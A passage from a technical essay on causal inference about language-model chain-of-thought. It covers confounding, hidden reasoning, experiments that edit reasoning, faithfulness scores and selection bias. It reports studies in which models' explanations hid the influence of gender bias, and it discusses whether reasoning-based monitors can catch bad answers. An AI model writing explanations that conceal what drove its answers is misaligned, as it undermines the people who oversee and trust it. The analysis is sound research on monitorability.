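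Positivity rarely fails in principle, since standard sampling gives every token some probability. But many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, or always take the most likely one, so some texts have zero probability. Researchers can't estimate the effects of those texts from logs, but they can still insert the texts if they have access to the model.

### Whether hidden activations are a confounder

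While a network processes text, it computes many internal values called activations. These influence both the reasoning and the answer but don't appear in any transcript, so they look like the kind of unobserved shared cause that makes the effect in a bow graph unidentifiable.

In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activations at the end of the prompt do not confound the relationship between the reasoning and the answer if the prompt is on record. The activations at each position are a fixed function of the tokens up to that position, so the activations at the end of the prompt, H = h(Z), have only one value for any given prompt Z. Because H does not vary for a given prompt, it cannot make the reasoning and the answer vary together. Adjusting for the prompt therefore also adjusts for H, even if nobody measures H.

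The activations that the network computes while writing the reasoning also depend on the reasoning tokens, and they mediate the text's effect on the answer. An experimenter who edits the text must let the network recompute them, because reusing stored activations from the original text would be a different intervention.

Training data can also be a confounder when a log pools several models. Bynum and Cho (2024) point out in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* that all the variables they sample from a language model have a common ancestor in its training data. This ancestor is constant for a single model but can differ between models. For example, an update might make a model both cite more sources and give more correct answers. Citations and correct answers would then be correlated in the log even if citing sources had no effect on accuracy, so the analyst needs to know which version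 produced each answer.

### Early commitment across prompts

Activations cause confounding when an analyst compares answers to different prompts without adjusting for the prompt. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The prompt alone determines each answer, and the model then writes reasoning that supports that answer 90% of the time.

| Answer fixed by the prompt | Reasoning supports | Questions | Answered yes |
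|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 450 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 0 |
| No | No | 450 | 0 |

The model answers yes to 450 of the 500 questions for which its reasoning supports yes (0.9) and to 50 of the other 500 (0.1), a difference of 0.8. But the reasoning has no effect within each prompt, because the prompt fixes the answer whatever the model writes. The adjustment formula gives a yes rate of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for both kinds of reasoning.

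A log with one run per question isn't enough to detect this. If the model instead chose its reasoning at random and then followed it 90% of the time, the log would show the same gap of 0.8, but the reasoning would cause all of it. Running each question many times would distinguish the two possibilities.

There is good evidence that something like early commitment happens. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. They tested five small models on four tasks and measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, but 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which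 written reasoning improved accuracy the most.

The text can still affect the answer even when a probe succeeds. On the anachronism task, substituting reasoning that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of each model's answers. The two results are compatible if p(y | z, x) is nearly the same for every x that the model is likely to write but different for an x that it would almost never write. Anyone who claims that reasoning had no effect should therefore say which texts they are comparing.

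Early commitment also varies between questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they had a probe predict the final answer from the model's activations and another language model predict it from the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mainly requires recall, the probe was accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both predictors began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, their measure of the mismatch between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the tests was smaller for GPT-OSS, which had mismatches of 0.435 and 0.227.

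A log that mixes both kinds of question can show a gap larger than the average effect of the reasoning, even if that effect is real. Suppose half the questions behave like the invented example, and on the other half the model picks its reasoning at random and always follows it. The reasoning then matches the answer 95% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.9, but the average effect is only 0.5.

Repeating a single question avoids this problem. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked an 8-billion-parameter model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs, under five system prompts and with extended reasoning on or off, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Extended reasoning was on for nine of the 10 correct answers.

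Runs with identical prompts and settings start from identical activations, so any difference in their answers must come from sampling. Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to examine 22 runs just before the recommendation. Its output was "walk" for five of the six runs that later recommended driving, compared with 17% of its outputs on unrelated prompts. Jo considers this consistent with a default of walking that long reasoning occasionally overrides, but six runs are too few to support much.

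### What a single answer would have been

Chatzi and colleagues explain that different samplers can produce the same probabilities but imply different counterfactuals. The formula for p(y | z, x) therefore does not determine whether a model would have approved a particular application if the model had written something else.

Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.6 after text x and 0.3 after text x′, and the sampler draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1. Sampler A refuses whenever U is below the probability of refusal. Sampler B does the same when that probability is at least 0.5, but otherwise it refuses when U is near the top of the range, which after x′ means above 0.7. Both samplers refuse with probability 0.6 after x and 0.3 after x′. If the model wrote x and refused, U must have been below 0.6. If the text had been x′ and U had stayed the same, sampler A would have refused again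 with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, while sampler B would certainly have approved.

Chatzi et al. and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) both remove the ambiguity by specifying a sampler, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The resulting counterfactuals are correct for a deployed model only if that model's sampler works the same way.

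Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token, because restarting from the same seed partway through the text would match the random numbers to the wrong tokens. If a model always takes the most likely token, there is no noise, and an ordinary intervention answers the counterfactual question.

### Incomplete context and hidden reasoning

Identification fails if Z leaves out something the model received that varied between cases. Many services place a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer, before the user's message. A system prompt that never changes doesn't cause this problem, although the results then apply only to that prompt. But suppose a shop instructs its model to promote one brand in some weeks and a rival brand in others. The reasoning will praise whichever brand the answer recommends, even if the praise has no effect on the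 recommendation. An analyst who can't see the instructions can't remove this association. Retrieved documents, saved memories and web search results are also part of the context.

Commercial services also hide much of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, as of November 2026 the visible text of a Claude model's thinking is always a summary, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Newer models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for the summary. A different model writes the summary, and the model that does the thinking never receives it.

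The graph is therefore summary ← hidden reasoning → answer. The summary appears above the answer on the screen, but it cannot have affected that answer. Developers also can't intervene on the hidden reasoning by rewriting the text they get back. When they return a thinking block whose text Anthropic has omitted, the server restores the original from an encrypted copy and ignores anything they typed in its place.

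Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API can't see the reasoning tokens either. By default, GPT-5.6 models also receive available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so a transcript of every visible message can still omit some of what influenced the answer.

A model with hidden reasoning may also write visible reasoning. The visible text is an input to the answer and may well affect it, but the hidden text can influence both the visible text and the answer. Suppose that, for one fixed prompt, the hidden reasoning concludes yes in half of the runs and no in the other half, and that the visible reasoning agrees with it 90% of the time. If the answer always follows the hidden reasoning, the gap of 0.8 appears again, and this time adjusting for the prompt does not remove it.

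Someone who has the hidden text can adjust for it. Fu and colleagues treat this thinking as a separate variable, T, which comes before the visible reasoning. The earlier proof then gives

P(y | do(x), z, t) = p(y | z, t, x)

Models that people can download and run themselves make it possible to show that stated reasoning affects the answer. For example, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to manage the full reasoning of its open-weight models. OpenAI does not offer the full reasoning of its hosted models.

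Some experimental models do part of their reasoning in continuous states, which are lists of numbers that pass from one step to the next without becoming words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats these states as variables in a causal model and intervenes on them. If the states follow deterministically from the recorded text, they are like other activations and add no confounding for a fixed prompt. If random noise enters them, they can differ between two runs with the same prompt and confound the effect of the written reasoning on the answer.

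### Selected answers and texts that occur once

A service may generate several answers and show only one. If its choice depends on both the reasoning and the answer, selection can create an association between them. Suppose that for some prompt the reasoning supports yes or no at random, and the answer is independently yes or no at random. A filter keeps every response in which the two match but discards eight out of nine in which they don't. Matches then make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/9) = 90% of the responses that users see, and the gap is again 0.8. An analyst could avoid this bias by recording the discarded responses too.

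A length limit can also act as a filter. In Jo's first full set of runs, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens, extended reasoning seemed to reduce the share of wrong recommendations to between 45% and 95%, depending on the system prompt. But 31 of the 35 runs without a recommendation had run out of tokens before they finished reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the share was between 85% and 100%, about the same as without extended reasoning.

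Even a complete record may be too thin to yield an estimate. A reasoning text of several hundred words will almost never occur twice, so a log will contain one case of it and none of the alternative. For a short answer, someone with the model's weights can read p(y | z, x) directly from the network's output, and can do the same for any other text. An analyst who has only a log has to group texts into kinds, such as those that mention income and those that do not. By the same derivation as before, for kind k,

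P(y | k, z) = Σ_x p(y | z, x) p(x | z, k)

where the sum runs over all texts of that kind. This is the probability of y if we replaced the reasoning with a random text of kind k from those the model would write for that prompt. The difference between two kinds is the counterpart of the natural effect of a text on its readers, so it includes the effects of features such as length. Estimating it still requires several runs of each prompt.

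### Explanations written after the answer

The model writes a post-hoc explanation E after sampling the answer, so

E = q(Z, Y, U_E)

where q is again the network and its sampler. Arrows lead from the prompt and the answer to the explanation, and none leads back. Setting E to any text leaves the equation for Y unchanged, so P(y | do(e), z) = P(y | z).

An explanation written after the answer will usually still be strongly associated with it, because the model reads the answer when it writes the explanation and the prompt influences both. For example, a postcode in a loan application might lead a model to refuse the loan and later to mention the local housing market, although the remark about housing played no part in the refusal.

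The relevant order is the one in which the model generated the text, since an interface can display an explanation above an answer that came first. An instruction to answer and then justify the answer can affect the answer because it is part of the prompt. For example, it can make the answer more cautious, but that is an effect of the instruction, not of the explanation that follows. A service may also discard answers whose explanations fail some check. The explanation then affects which answer the user sees, but not what the model answered in that run.

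### The text and the reason it gives

Suppose a loan model writes, "The income is too low, so the application should be refused", and then refuses. An experimenter replaces this text with an argument for approval, and the model approves. The text clearly affects the decision, but the experimenter changed both the remark about income and the stated conclusion, so the conclusion alone may explain the approval. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that many such experiments have this problem. It finds that models' sensitivity to corrupted reasoning reflects the explicit answers in the text, which can override a model's own correct computation.

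Whether the applicant's actual income affects the answer is a separate question that needs its own comparison, because the model can read the income in the application as well as in its own reasoning.

| Claim | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The text affects the decision | The reasoning | The application |
| The stated reason affects the decision | The clause about income | The application and the rest of the reasoning, including its conclusion |
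| The applicant's income affects the decision | The income in the application | The rest of the application, while the model writes new reasoning |

Reasoning can be faithful without affecting the answer, and it can also affect the answer without mentioning what shaped it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) added hints about the answer to models' prompts and found that the models' written reasoning had a significant effect on their answers even when it did not mention the hint. How much of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning is a question about mediation.

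Reasoning can also help predict an answer without causing it. In the example with 1,000 questions, a person who read only the reasoning could predict the answer correctly 90% of the time, even though rewriting the reasoning would change none of the answers. Reading it could be enough for someone who wants advance warning of a bad answer, but correcting it would not improve the answers.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) draws the same distinction for activations. A probe on the activations could detect faulty reasoning with an AUC of 0.95, but four kinds of intervention on this signal failed, and the paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". At least one of these failures is weak evidence, because inserting activations from correct reasoning into runs with faulty reasoning made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero, which would have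 hidden any benefit.

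## Experiments that edit the stated reasoning

Bao and colleagues point out that different causal structures can produce the same observed data but respond differently to an intervention. Replacing a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes can therefore distinguish causal structures that look the same in a log. In the earlier example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, new reasoning would change the answers if the model followed its reasoning, but not if the prompt had already determined them.

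### Four causal structures

Fu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on ten language models. They divided each run into an instruction Z (which contains the question), the written reasoning X and the answer Y. Five of the models were reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of thinking, T, before the reasoning they present. Fu and colleagues changed one variable at a time and held the others fixed. They replaced the reasoning or the thinking with random reasoning chains, and they biased the instruction by adding a remark such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. They measured accuracy on mathematical and logical problems.

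To decide whether a change mattered, they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. They drew an arrow from the changed variable to the answer only if the p-value was below 0.01. This gives four possible structures, and the last two columns show how often each occurred among 30 combinations of model and task.

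| Structure | Arrows into the answer | Interpretation by Fu and colleagues | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | From the reasoning only | The reasoning produces the answer | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | From the instruction only | The reasoning explains an answer already reached | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | From both | A mixture of the two | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | From neither | The model recalls a memorized answer | 27% | 3% |

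For reasoning models, an effect of either the thinking or the written reasoning counts as an arrow from the reasoning.

The accuracies of GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 show how much the results depend on the task and the model. FOLIO and LogiQA test logical reasoning.

| Task | GPT-4, own reasoning | GPT-4, random reasoning | R1, own reasoning | R1, random reasoning | R1, random thinking |
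|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit addition | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.278 | 0.994 |
| Three-digit multiplication | 0.816 | 0.040 | 0.990 | 0.652 | 0.988 |
| FOLIO | 0.686 | 0.637 | 0.799 | 0.637 | 0.784 |
| LogiQA | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.807 | 0.740 | 0.806 |

Random reasoning almost eliminated GPT-4's ability to multiply but made no real difference to its addition. A wrong hint did lower its addition accuracy, though, to 0.826. Fu and colleagues therefore classify GPT-4 as a chain on multiplication and a common cause on addition.

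DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at addition fell to 0.278 when it was given random reasoning. This shows that the reasoning text affects the answer, but not that R1 needs written steps to do addition. It might be able to add without them, as GPT-4 can, and still follow whatever text comes before the answer.

Replacing R1's thinking changed its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task. But the written steps that followed the thinking stayed in place, so the experiment tested only the direct effect of the thinking on the answer. If R1 worked out a product while thinking and then copied it into the written steps, replacing the thinking would not change the answer, even though the thinking had determined it, because the steps would still contain the product.

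The test of the instruction has the same limitation. A hint might change a model's answer by changing the reasoning it writes, but Fu and colleagues kept the original reasoning when they added the hint. Classifying a model as a chain therefore means only that they detected no direct effect of the hint, and the model could still be easy to mislead.

Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives models better causal structures. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this way, the number of tasks classified as chains rose from one to four out of six. However, the average effect of the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible effect. The count rose because the hint's direct effect was no longer significant on three tasks. On one of these, LogiQA, it fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%. On addition, the hint's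 effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%, but this did not change the count because the effect was already significant.

### Why a non-significant result does not remove an arrow

A missing arrow in a causal diagram means that there is no effect, but a non-significant test does not establish this, partly because a small sample can miss a small effect.

With DeepSeek-R1, Fu and colleagues drew an arrow when a wrong hint lowered accuracy at addition by 1.8 percentage points, but not when random thinking lowered accuracy on FOLIO by 1.5 points. These are net losses of nine correct answers out of 500 on addition and three out of 204 on FOLIO. If no items moved in the opposite direction, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.004 for nine items and p = 0.25 for three. At least eight items, or 3.9% of FOLIO, have to change for p to fall below 0.01, so the test could not have detected a smaller effect on FOLIO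 at that threshold.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel. GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO fell by 4.9 points with random reasoning, a net loss of 10 correct answers, but the result was not significant. If, for example, 20 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the p-value would be about 0.1, even though replacing the reasoning changed whether the model was right on 30 of the 204 items. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy at all. Fu and colleagues classify GPT-4's result on FOLIO as isolation, which they associate with memorized answers, but the test can't rule out a substantial effect of the reasoning.

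An interval for the size of each effect would be more informative than just whether an arrow is present. If the interval excluded any effect large enough to matter, it would support leaving out the arrow for that replacement text, though a different replacement might still change the answer.

### Newer experiments

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the version of DeepSeek-R1 in these experiments from May 2025, so neither result describes the latest models. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a different edit on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The harder a task was for a model, the more closely its continuation followed the corrupted step. This fits the finding that GPT-4 needed the written steps for multiplication but not for addition.

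The more recent study doesn't test newer models. Outside researchers can't easily run these experiments on hosted models whose developers hide the reasoning, so much of the evidence comes from smaller models that anyone can download.

Jia and Mu argue that their result is a problem for monitoring models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks, they say, the model ignores its reasoning, so the text gives a monitor no information. I don't think this follows, because text that has no effect on the answer can still predict it, as in the example where readers of the reasoning would be right 90% of the time. Jia and Mu also argue that on hard tasks, errors spread before a monitor can intervene. This matters if the monitor must correct the reasoning, but is less of a problem if it can read the whole text and block the answer.

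### What an edit identifies

The previous section showed that P(y | do(x), z) = p(y | z, x) when the model's full context is on record. Replacing the reasoning x with another text x′ therefore identifies p(y | z, x′), the model's response to the inserted text. But people usually want to know about reasoning that the model writes itself, and the model might almost never write x′.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested whether unnatural edits change the process they are supposed to measure. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 additions of three-digit numbers along with reasoning in a standard format. To add 111 and 435, for example, the text calculates

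111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

They then changed one number and checked whether the next result changed to match. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that relies on it should write 641 instead of 541. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average across the five steps in their main analysis, but only 21.1% of the time for this step.

The number 511 appears twice, first as a result and then as an input to the next sum. Editing both copies had a very different effect from editing only one, so the single edit is weak evidence that the model mostly ignores the step.

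| Number edited | Model followed the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The same thing happened at the end of the reasoning, where the final sum appears twice more before the model answers. Editing only the last copy never changed the answer, but editing both changed it 99.2% of the time. An experimenter who edited one copy at a time could easily have concluded that the text had little or no effect.

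*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also tries to measure the effect of individual steps. It makes small random changes to the numbers in a step, has the model answer at that point, and checks whether the answer matches the one the model gave after its full reasoning. It calls steps with little effect "decorative". It also perturbs the step's context, which should help when the same information appears in more than one place.

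Kang and colleagues next looked at attention, the mechanism by which a network determines how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 other, unedited additions and imposed them on the edited runs. The model followed the edit 73.3% of the time with these patterns, compared with 21.1% when attention could change freely. As a control, they imposed patterns from edited runs, and the model followed the edit 14.7% of the time. An inconsistent number evidently shifts attention so that the number has less influence.

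They also let the model continue writing after an edit. In a sample of 60 that they labelled by hand, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding a step that compensated for the error or by overriding the incorrect result. A high rate of correct answers therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was irrelevant, because a correction is also reasoning and may affect the answer.

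Kang and colleagues describe these findings as evidence that an intervention can change the causal mechanism. In terms of the equations behind do(x), the mechanism stays the same, because the same network reads both the original and the edited text. It responds differently when the text contradicts itself. The 21.1% therefore correctly measures the response to that edit, but it does not show that the step matters in only about a fifth of ordinary runs.

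Imposing attention patterns from other problems is also unnatural, so the 73.3% isn't the figure for ordinary runs either. Kang and colleagues found similar but mostly weaker patterns at a few other steps, and it is unclear how far the result extends beyond short additions.

### Replacing reasoning with more natural text

One way to avoid strange edits is to use text the model wrote itself. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) did this with a model that makes navigation decisions from images. It took one piece of the model's own reasoning, which concluded that the right move was to turn right, and inserted it in every case. This text has a reasonable probability across all images, but perhaps almost none after an image of a road that turns left. A model might respond to that mismatch between image and text much as GPT-OSS-20B responded to the mismatch between 511 and 611.

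Resampling avoids this mismatch. The experimenter stops the model just before a step, has it write the step many times from the same context, and lets each version continue to an answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) resamples steps to find out which ones matter, according to *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026).

Suppose a loan model writes the next step of its reasoning 100 times for the same application. In 60 runs the step is about income, and the model refuses the loan in 48 of them (80%). In the other 40 the step is about savings, and the model refuses the loan in 12 (30%). Since the context is identical in every run, the difference in refusal rates is an effect of the step, including its effect through the later text.

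However, resampling can only compare texts that the model produces. A model that is good at addition will write 111 + 400 = 511 almost every time, so there are almost no other results to compare with 511. Resampling would show little or no effect of the number even if the rest of the calculation depended on it completely. The experimenter can insert 611 instead, but then has to consider how the model responds to the inconsistency.

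Resampling shows whether it matters which of the model's usual reasoning texts it writes. Random reasoning, as in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, shows whether the model can still answer correctly when the text is useless.

### Cited and influential concepts

Neither method directly tests whether the reasons in a text are the real ones. An experimenter can do this by editing the question instead and comparing the effect on the model's answer with its explanation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

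They turn this comparison into a measure of faithfulness in three steps. The causal effect of a concept, such as the candidates' genders, is the amount by which the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes. If P is the original distribution and P′ the distribution after the change, the effect is

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ_y P′(y) ln [P′(y) / P(y)]

averaged over all the alternative values of the concept. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the answers do not change. In the nursing example, the first candidate's share rises from 0.26 to 0.70, so the effect of swapping the genders is

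0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and altered questions. It is zero for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measures across all the concepts in a question.

For example, suppose gender, age and skills have effects of 0.42, 0.05 and 0.01, and the explanations mention them 0%, 60% and 85% of the time. (Only the figures for gender come from the experiment.) The correlation between effect size and mention rate is −0.98, because the explanations mention a concept more often when its effect is smaller.

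To apply this to whole datasets, Matton and colleagues had another language model identify the concepts in each question and write the altered versions. Since running each question many times is expensive, they used a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have similarly sized effects. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found explanations that hid the influence of social bias and of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

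The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it also works when the developer hides the reasoning. But it depends on the other model changing only one concept. If an edit to a candidate's gender also made the candidate sound less qualified, the measured effect of gender would include the effect of the new wording.

The score also ignores the direction and absolute size of causal effects. An explanation that praises a candidate's age can be scored as faithful even if age counted against the candidate. Because the score is a correlation, dividing all the causal effects by 100 would leave it unchanged, so a model could get a very low score for failing to mention an influence that hardly affected its answers.

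A high score also doesn't show that the explanation affected the answer, since even a post-hoc explanation can be faithful.

### Concepts shared by reasoning and answer

More recently, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the relevant concepts inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, they used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They treated each feature as a concept and ran every question twice, once with the model answering directly and once with it answering after a chain of thought. In both runs, they recorded which features were active when the model gave its answer.

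They then removed the features that the two runs shared and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. If r is the original activation and r′ the activation without the shared features, the score is

Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′)

where ŷ is the model's answer. They interpret a larger fall as evidence of a more faithful chain of thought.

The shared features matter, because removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, usually had almost no effect across five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. But the amount of overlap between the runs did not predict the size of the effect well. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, barely better than chance. Some features that mattered corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning.

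I don't think a large Δp shows that the chain of thought is faithful or that it affects the answer. In the main version of the test, Wang and colleagues removed features from the run without written reasoning, so the result shows that these features support the direct answer and are also active after the chain of thought. But the question might fix the answer, and the model might then write reasoning to justify it. Features that the question activates could then be present in both runs and support the answer in both, giving a large Δp even though the reasoning had no effect. Wang and colleagues report similar effects when they removed the features from the run with reasoning, and they checked that the features did not merely encode which answer the model was about to give, but neither result rules out this possibility.

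They also analysed only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. They did this to separate improvements in accuracy from faithfulness, but it excludes every case in which the reasoning changed the answer, which is where an effect of the reasoning would be easiest to see.

### Scoring only correct answers

Some researchers instead restrict their analysis to questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan show how this selection changes the result. They reviewed 18 papers and found that two included analyses limited to correct answers. They also found other kinds of selection, such as keeping only cases in which a hint changed the answer. They did not choose the papers to be representative, so the review doesn't show how common the practice is.

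Let C = 1 if the model answers the original question correctly, and let A = 1 if its answer changes appropriately after an edit. The score for all questions is E[A], because the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the proportion of 1s. The score for correctly answered questions is E[AC]/E[C]. The gap between them is

Δ = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

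The last step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that E[C] = P(C = 1). No causal assumptions are necessary. Selecting correct answers raises the score if appropriate changes are more common on questions the model gets right, and lowers it if they are less common. The score stays the same if A and C are uncorrelated or if every answer is correct.

To measure the gap, Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems made up of linked operations. They changed an intermediate value and had a program calculate the new correct answer, so A = 1 if the model gave that answer. The model GLM-5.3 produced these results on 1,000 problems:

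| | Changed appropriately | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The score is (299 + 208)/1,000 = 50.7% for all problems and 299/515 = 58.1% for those that the model originally got right. The gap is 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The formula gives the same result:

(0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 ≈ 0.074

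Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the intervals for the two smallest included zero. In a pooled analysis of all four models, the odds of an appropriate change were 1.70 times as high when the original answer was correct as when it was wrong. Much of the evidence comes from GLM-5.3, but the association remained significant without it (p = 0.025).

Pan and Pan changed a line in the problem and had the model solve the new version from scratch, rather than editing the model's own reasoning. A model that is good at a particular kind of arithmetic will tend to solve both versions, so the correlation between A and C is unsurprising. The formula still applies to experiments that edit the reasoning, although the size of the gap may be different.

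### Explaining the gap

Difficulty could account for the gap if harder problems make both correct answers and appropriate changes less likely. Selecting correct answers would then select easier problems. Pan and Pan used the number of operations that could be edited, D, as a measure of difficulty and split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first part comes from differences between problems with different numbers of operations, and the second from variation among problems with the same number. For GLM-5.3, the first part made up 42.8% of the gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points.

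This does not mean that difficulty caused 42.8% of the gap. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was only 26.6%. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. As it rose from one to eleven, the proportion of correct original answers fell from 75% to 30%, but the proportion of appropriate changes fell from 92% with one operation to 38% with three, then rose to 55% with eleven.

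Another possible explanation is that models sometimes take shortcuts. A model might get the right answer by following its reasoning or by copying a cue in the problem, so correctness is a collider, a common effect of relying on the reasoning and having a shortcut. Analyzing only correct answers could therefore distort the score.

The main experiments did not confirm this explanation. A simplified version of the shortcut theory predicted gaps 6 to 12 times as large as those Pan and Pan observed. They included cues in the problems, but their detector found no cases in which a model used one. However, the detector could miss a model that silently copied a correct cue, and 72% of the cues were correct, so the experiments do not rule out shortcuts.

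In a separate small experiment, models were told to rely on a stated value. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in all 12 cases where the value was wrong, and therefore answered incorrectly each time. An analysis limited to correct answers would have excluded these cases, even though they were the clearest evidence that the model could disregard its own calculations.

Analysing only correct answers is reasonable if the claim is only about them. For a claim about a model's reasoning in general, Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case in which the experimenter can tell what an appropriate change would be. This is straightforward in arithmetic, but many questions in ordinary language have no single correct answer after an edit. Even in arithmetic, an appropriate change after an initially wrong answer is hard to interpret, since it may reflect careful reasoning on the second problem or luck.

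## Claims about the path an effect takes

Editing experiments can show whether stated reasoning affects an answer. People often go further and claim that a prompt produced an answer through the reasoning in between, or that an explanation raised trust by improving users' understanding. These claims about the path an effect takes need extra assumptions. But if a measured path carries the whole effect, researchers can use it to estimate the effect's size even when the cause and the outcome share an unobserved cause.

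### The front-door criterion

The usual example is smoking. Unobserved genetic factors might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, so comparing smokers with non-smokers would not isolate the effect of smoking. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains that researchers might still identify this effect if smoking caused cancer only through tar in the lungs and they could measure the tar. They would estimate smoking's effect on tar and tar's effect on cancer, then combine the two.

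Pearl's front-door criterion gives the conditions under which this works. A measured mediator M meets the criterion for the effect of X on Y if

1. all of X's effect on Y passes through M;
2. X and M have no common cause, recorded or unrecorded;
3. among cases with the same X, no other cause influences both M and Y.

The front-door formula, which Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, set out along with these conditions, is then

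P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The inner sum is the formula for the effect of M on Y, adjusting for X. The outer sum weights the result by how often each value of M follows x.

We can apply this to the two-model example, in which half of the users read the explanation, and 80% of readers and 40% of non-readers trust the model. Suppose the company also tests whether users understand how the model works. These figures are invented:

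| | Share who understand | Trust, if they understand | Trust, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Did not read | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

If everybody understood, the share who trust the model would be 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.70. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.50. Therefore

P(trust | do(read)) = 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65

P(trust | do(not read)) = 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.55

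The effect is 0.10, and the shared cause accounts for the other 0.30 of the raw gap. The company didn't need to measure that cause or know what it was. This agrees with the Tian–Pearl condition, because the arc connects reading to trust, not to understanding, which is reading's only child.

Other causal structures could have produced the same table, and the company cannot tell from its four columns which one is true. The proportion who trust the model is 0.30 higher among readers than among non-readers with the same level of understanding. Under the formula's assumptions, this difference comes from the shared cause, but reading may also reassure people directly. If it does, and there is no shared cause, reading raises trust by the full 0.40. Alternatively, some users may have a technical background that both helps them understand the model and makes them trust it. In that case, the table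 is compatible with reading having no effect on trust.

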